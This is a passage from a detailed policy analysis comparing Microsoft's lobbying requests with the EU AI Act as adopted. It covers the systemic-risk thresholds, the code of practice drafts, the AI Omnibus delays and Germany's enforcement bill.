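Providers of open-source models do not have to supply either kind of documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the EU completed in 2025.

Article 51 places a model in the higher tier, for models that pose a systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also change the criteria as the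 technology develops, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

A model like Falcon, trained on 384 chips for two months, falls far below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If each chip managed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for the hardware of the time, training took about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model by standard methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The definition of systemic risk in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* covers serious harm to public health, safety,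 security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through products built on the model. The provider must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Separately, it must notify the Commission that the model meets the criteria for systemic risk.

### How the law compares with Smith's requests

| Smith's request, June 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
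|---|---|---|
| Duties on a defined class of highly capable models | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Met |
| Risk management, testing and monitoring of high-risk systems, and an EU register | Required | Met |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and identifying artificial content | Required, including for text | Met |
| Duties divided by layer of the technology stack | Separate duties for models and applications, but not for datacentres | Partly met |
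| Safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Human overseers must be able to stop a high-risk system; no second brake in the datacentre | Partly met |
| Duties on datacentre operators | The model's provider must secure the infrastructure | Absent |
| Licences for models and datacentres | Notification for the most capable models, but no licences | Absent |
| Customer checks, which Smith recommended but did not ask the EU to require | No such duty | Absent |
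| Third-party audits in public procurement | No such rule | Absent |
| Computing power and model access for academics | No such provision | Absent |

Smith got most of what he asked for on models and applications but almost nothing on infrastructure. The Act's method of choosing the top tier of models also resembles Microsoft's May proposal, which would have selected them by computing power at first and by capabilities later.

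A match between a request and the law does not prove that Microsoft influenced the law. Several of the matching rules were already in the Commission's draft when Smith endorsed them. The top tier is a better candidate for Microsoft's influence, because the company asked for something like it in June and again in October, before the deal. But by November the negotiators needed a compromise between Parliament, which wanted duties on every model, and three governments that wanted codes of conduct. Heavier rules for the largest models were an obvious solution, and the negotiators might well have reached it without Microsoft.

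The more detailed requests in Microsoft's September paper had mixed results. Article 55 does not mention independent experts, and the environmental duties were reduced to documenting the model's energy use. But the rules on marking artificial content cover text, and the summary of training data stayed in the law and was broadened from copyrighted data in Parliament's version to all training content. Microsoft also failed in its October attempt to exempt less capable models from the law.

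### Who is responsible for a hiring tool?

Suppose a small software vendor builds a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool uses a language model that another firm trained, and runs the model on Microsoft's cloud. An employer buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview. The law classes such a tool as high-risk.

| | Microsoft's 2023 scheme | Parliament's text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
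| Vendor | High-risk duties and existing discrimination law | High-risk duties | High-risk duties |
| Model's developer | Testing, risk assessment and a licence, but only if the model is highly capable | Risk, data and testing duties for any model, and help for the vendor | Documentation and copyright duties for any model; testing and risk duties only for systemic risk |
| Microsoft as cloud host | A licence and security duties if the model is highly capable; customer checks in sensitive cases | A written agreement to help the vendor comply, if hosting counts as a service used in the tool | The same |
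| Employer | Existing law and duties on how it uses the tool | Human oversight, monitoring, record-keeping and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Human oversight, monitoring and record-keeping |

The vendor's and the employer's duties are similar under all three. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2024) requires the employer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer that suspects the tool is causing serious harm must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities. The AI Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

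The allocations differ most on the developer's responsibility for bias. The tool might, for example, rank women too low because of patterns in the model's original training data. Parliament would have required the model's developer to look for such bias and reduce it before release, even in a modest model. Microsoft's scheme would have imposed no specific duty on the developer of a model below the frontier. Under the final Act, the developer must tell the vendor about the model's limitations, and the two must agree in writing what help the vendor will get. But the developer need not correct the bias unless the model poses a systemic risk. The vendor can test for it, adjust the tool or choose another model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, adapting a model makes a company its provider only in exceptional cases, so the vendor would not normally take on the developer's duties.

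The result changes if the employer buys no hiring tool and uses a general chatbot to rank CVs. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to help, but Article 25 exempts a supplier that has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Parliament's text had no such exemption. The outcome under the final law is close to what Microsoft wanted in 2021, in its example of the restaurant that scans CVs. It is risky for small employers, who may not realise that they have become providers.

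Which allocation suits Microsoft depends on its role. As a cloud host, it does best under the final Act because it needs no datacentre licence, although its own scheme might have burdened smaller hosts more. As a developer of models below the frontier, it would prefer its own scheme because it would have no specific obligations. For its most capable models, the final Act is probably easier because it requires a notification instead of a licence. Microsoft also benefits from the final Act as an employer, since private employers generally don't have to assess effects on fundamental rights.

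Microsoft also sells hiring software through its subsidiary LinkedIn. When it builds that software on another company's model, it is in the vendor's position. Parliament's text would have been better for Microsoft in that case, because the model's developer would have had to deal with bias before Microsoft received the model.

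## 2025 and 2026: complying with the Act and asking for changes to it

The AI Act's bans were the first of its main rules to apply, in February 2025. On 15 January 2025, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described the company's preparations in *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act*. She wrote mainly for business customers who wanted to use Microsoft's AI without breaking the new law. Many of the law's details were still unsettled, and Microsoft was also asking governments to keep the requirements light.

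### Preparing for the bans

Microsoft first reviewed its products already on the market. It sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to identify systems that might involve a banned practice, and specialists followed up on unclear answers. Teams building new AI systems now answer the same questions. Crampton did not report how many systems the review had flagged or whether Microsoft had changed any of them.

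The company also wrote the bans into its internal policy and began preparing guidance to stop sales staff from marketing general-purpose AI for banned uses. On its compliance page, *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act*, Microsoft calls this policy its Restricted Use Policy and says employees must consult it before developing or deploying an AI system. It also changed its contracts; for example, its code of conduct for generative AI now expressly forbids customers to use the services for social scoring.

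Crampton took a different approach to high-risk uses, which are legal but regulated. She accepted that a supplier like Microsoft must support a customer who builds a Microsoft tool into a high-risk system, and called this "shared responsibility". She announced no contractual ban on such uses, although under Article 25 a clear ban could have released Microsoft from the duty to help. Much of the support is documentation, including 33 "Transparency Notes" published since 2019 on what Microsoft's AI tools can and cannot do. These notes are further evidence against Microsoft's 2022 claim that a supplier could meet none of the high-risk requirements.

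The customer still has to work out whether its use is high-risk, test the finished system and arrange human oversight. Microsoft offered software to help with some of this, such as Purview Compliance Manager, which tracks compliance with various laws, and PyRIT, an open-source tool that probes AI systems for possible harms. Microsoft sells some of this software, so it had a business reason to help, as it had with its AI Assurance Program in 2023.

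Crampton counted more than 60 further pieces of rule-making and guidance that would settle what the Act meant in practice. Microsoft was discussing these with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and with national authorities and European standards organisations. She encouraged customers to take part too, and singled out the question of when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider. Microsoft shared its customers' interest in that question, because customers who feared taking on a provider's duties might decide not to adapt a model.

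### Requests on the code of practice

The most important of these pieces was the code of practice for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and about 1,000 participants attended the plenary sessions, according to Euronews. Microsoft took part and also sent its views to national governments. The Bundestag lobby register lists nine papers on the AI Act that Microsoft sent to German ministries between December 2024 and March 2026. The last also went to members of the Bundestag.

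In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, sent on 10 February 2025, Microsoft argued that the drafters had gone beyond the Act. The drafters wanted developers of the most capable models to commit a set percentage of engineering hours to safety work, report every six months on whether they were following their own safety rules, and give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request. Microsoft wanted new reports only when a model's risks had changed considerably. It also wanted to delete two copyright measures that, in its view, would make developers prove their innocence. Its complaint about engineering hours was good because a quota measures effort and could discourage a company from automating its tests.

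Microsoft returned to the subject on 8 April with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It welcomed the changes to the transparency section and no longer mentioned engineering hours or six-monthly reports, so the drafters had probably moved in its direction on some points. It still asked them to:

- make outside assessment of models with systemic risk optional;
- limit incident reporting to confirmed serious incidents, leaving out "near-misses";
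- take harmful manipulation off the list of systemic risks;
- require safety tests only in languages that the developer claims to support;
- drop the qualifications, such as a PhD, required of a developer's own testers;
- drop an early report on a model's expected risks, due four weeks after the developer notified the Commission.

The Act's preamble supported Microsoft's objection to mandatory outside testing, since it allows either internal or external testing. The lobby group DOT Europe had made a similar objection in March. But Microsoft's request again departed from its May 2023 proposal for outside testing. The company now wanted the code merely to encourage such testing, and only when a model posed new risks, its developer lacked the necessary expertise and qualified assessors were available. A company with hundreds of people working on responsible AI would rarely lack that expertise.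 Microsoft also treated outside testing as a way to fill gaps in knowledge, but much of its value comes from the tester having no stake in the result.

Microsoft's request on near-misses fits poorly with Smith's 2023 proposals, which were modeled on civil aviation. Airlines and regulators study near-misses because they reveal faults before anyone dies. Microsoft objected that the term was unclear and that the Act covers only actual incidents. A narrower definition would have made the term clear. The Act's limit to actual incidents is a fair reason to make near-miss reports voluntary, as Microsoft's detailed amendment proposed.

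Microsoft thought manipulation depended too much on the finished product to measure in a model, and pointed out that the Act already bans manipulative AI practices. This argument follows from how Microsoft divides duties across the technology stack. But the ban applies to what somebody does with a system, so it gives a model's developer no reason to find out beforehand how good the model is at deceiving people. The language request has a similar gap, because users can write to a model in languages its developer never advertised, where the safeguards may work less well.

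The objections to the PhD requirement and the early report were stronger. Good testers may come from security or engineering teams, and a developer might still be training the model four weeks after notification. But under Microsoft's 2023 plan, developers would notify a regulator before a large training run, on the assumption that early information is worth having.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, have accused large technology firms of weakening the code. Microsoft's papers show that it tried to make the code less demanding, but it only partly succeeded. The final code still lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers must assess. It also requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Microsoft failed to make outside evaluation optional,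 although the exceptions cover part of what it wanted.

### Which models should count as risky?

On 23 June 2025 Microsoft commented on the Commission's planned guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it asked the Commission to raise the threshold for systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, preferably before the duties began on 2 August. The Spanish compromise of November 2023 had used the same higher threshold, which would have taken a model like GPT-4 out of the top tier.

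Microsoft argued that the lower threshold had begun to catch less capable models than the legislators intended. Training runs had grown, so the argument is reasonable with respect to relative capability. But a model does not become less dangerous when someone builds a larger one, and Microsoft offered no evidence that models between the two thresholds were safe. Microsoft also wanted developers to have the option of using capability tests instead of a threshold, as it had in 2023.

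Microsoft made a better case about modified models. Under one option in the guidelines, the Commission would have added the computing power used to modify a model to the amount used to train it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and a small firm fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²³. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁵, just above the 10²⁵ threshold, so the small firm would become responsible for a model with systemic risk after adding only about 2 per cent. Microsoft pointed out that such a firm might not know the original figure, and might avoid making safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

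Other requests reflected Microsoft's position as a cloud company that hosts other developers' models. It wanted the original developer to remain responsible for a model sold through a platform like Microsoft's, and open-source models to keep their exemption from some of the Act's duties when a platform charges to host them. It also asked the Commission to confirm that restrictive licences, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4, do not count as open source. Microsoft opposed counting the computing power used to generate artificial training data, because developers often discard much of that data. However, excluding all of that computing power would let a developer move work from training into data generation and report a lower total.

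### Signing the code

The code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out in July, weeks before the duties took effect. Microsoft had asked for extra time for companies that signed. On 18 July Smith said Microsoft would probably sign but needed to read the documents first, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* dates the company's commitment to 30 July, alongside those of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Microsoft signed, as MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* confirms, but Meta refused to.

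Signatories agree to publish summaries of their training content and adopt a copyright policy, both of which the Act requires anyway. For models with systemic risk, the code also requires developers to apply a written safety framework throughout development, give the AI Office a report on the model's risks at release, and report serious incidents. Microsoft's signature covers the models for which it is the provider. OpenAI signed separately and is responsible for its own models.

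DLA Piper records that the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. This was two weeks after the Commission adopted its guidelines. Microsoft had not obtained a later start or a higher threshold by then. In practice it still had some time, because the Commission could not fine model providers under the Act until August 2026.

### The AI Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply on that same date in 2026, but some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce them, and the technical standards companies would use to show compliance did not exist. The European Commission gave these delays as its reasons for proposing the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025.

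The Commission first proposed a movable start date for the high-risk duties. Once it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, companies would have had six months to comply for listed uses such as hiring, and twelve months for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Even without that confirmation, the duties would have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the law firm CMS explains in *Digital omnibus on AI*. Trilogues had begun by April 2026, when another law firm, A&O Shearman, thought a political agreement was possible before the summer. The Omnibus adopted later that year postponed the high-risk duties.

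| Rules | Original start | Start after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives the vendor of a hiring tool another 16 months before the high-risk duties apply. While preparing, the vendor can use the documentation that model developers must already supply. But job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against a badly tested tool.

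Microsoft sells hiring software and so gains from the delay, but that does not show that it asked for one. Its register entry on the wider reform, *EU-Digitalomnibus Vorschlag der EU-Kommission* (2026), concerns data protection, where Microsoft wants clearer rules without changes to the GDPR's basic structure. Its separate entry on the AI Act was of little help in following the debate, because in August 2026 the summary still described Microsoft's aims for the 2023 trilogue, although the company had sent two more papers under that heading in March.

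### Germany's enforcement bill

National authorities enforce most of the Act outside the rules on general-purpose models, so each member state needs a law giving them powers. Germany's bill is abbreviated KI-MIG. Microsoft said in the lobby register that it wanted an efficient and workable system of supervision. It set out five objections in a paper dated February (Microsoft, 2026), which it sent to the digital ministry and members of the Bundestag on 2 March.

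Microsoft objected to inspectors using software interfaces to examine AI systems remotely. It feared inspectors might disrupt live services or see unrelated data, and wanted them to coordinate with the operator beforehand. The AI Act already allows authorities to carry out inspections and test products remotely. Secure connections and clear limits would be sensible, but requiring inspectors to coordinate every check in advance would make unannounced inspections impossible.

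The bill also lets authorities demand documents and data wherever a company stores them. Together with the Act, this power can extend to training data and, under certain conditions, source code. Microsoft warned of conflicts with other countries' laws and asked for rules on secure transfer and on what officials may do with the data. Authorities may also bring in outsiders for technical work, and Microsoft objected to the bill's lack of requirements for their qualifications, security vetting and handling of data. This was probably its strongest objection, since these outsiders could see customers' information and trade secrets, and vetting them would be a small burden on the authorities.

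Because several authorities would have the same powers, a company active in banking and public administration could face two investigations into similar matters. Microsoft proposed that one authority take the lead. This would save work for both companies and authorities, as long as the lead authority did not prevent a specialist regulator from acting.

Microsoft's last objection concerned BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. Under the bill, a BaFin order to withdraw or restrict an AI system would take effect at once, even if the provider challenged it in court. Microsoft wanted this only where there was a genuine and immediate risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A sudden withdrawal could harm banks that depend on the system, but Microsoft overstated the problem when it described enforcement without interim legal protection. German administrative courts can generally suspend such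 an order if the company applies. Under Microsoft's proposal, the provider could keep the system running during an appeal unless BaFin showed that the danger was urgent.

### Smith's statements in 2026

In February 2026, the month of the German paper, Smith said that AI companies do not need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety. Microsoft had done some voluntary work in this area, including a white paper on abusive AI-generated content that it presented to the EU institutions in March 2025. A letter titled *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content across the EU* (2025) introduced the white paper.

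Microsoft's lobbying on child sexual abuse material gives the remark some context. In *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2026), its full entry in the German register, the company supports the risk-based approach of a proposed EU regulation on such material. But it objects to allowing companies to search for the material only under official orders, because this would limit what they can do to prevent abuse. On this view, a law can hinder a company that wants to act. But the objection also shows that companies can act voluntarily only if the law permits it, and their efforts do nothing about other companies that are unwilling to act.

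By October 2026 Smith was calling for emergency brakes, incident reports and government sign-off on frontier models, and he wanted Britain rather than the EU to lead. The brakes and the sign-off revive his May 2023 proposals for safety brakes and licensing. It is consistent to want strict law for the most dangerous models and voluntary action elsewhere, but child safety is an odd example of a field that can do without law, because the harm is grave and some companies will not act on their own.

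His October position is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's requests on the code of practice. In April 2025 Microsoft had wanted outside assessment to be optional, but a government that must approve a model needs reliable evidence about it. Incident reports are easier to reconcile with those requests, because Microsoft had accepted them for confirmed serious incidents. British leadership would not exempt Microsoft from the AI Act for models it sells in the EU, because Britain is outside the EU and cannot change the Act.
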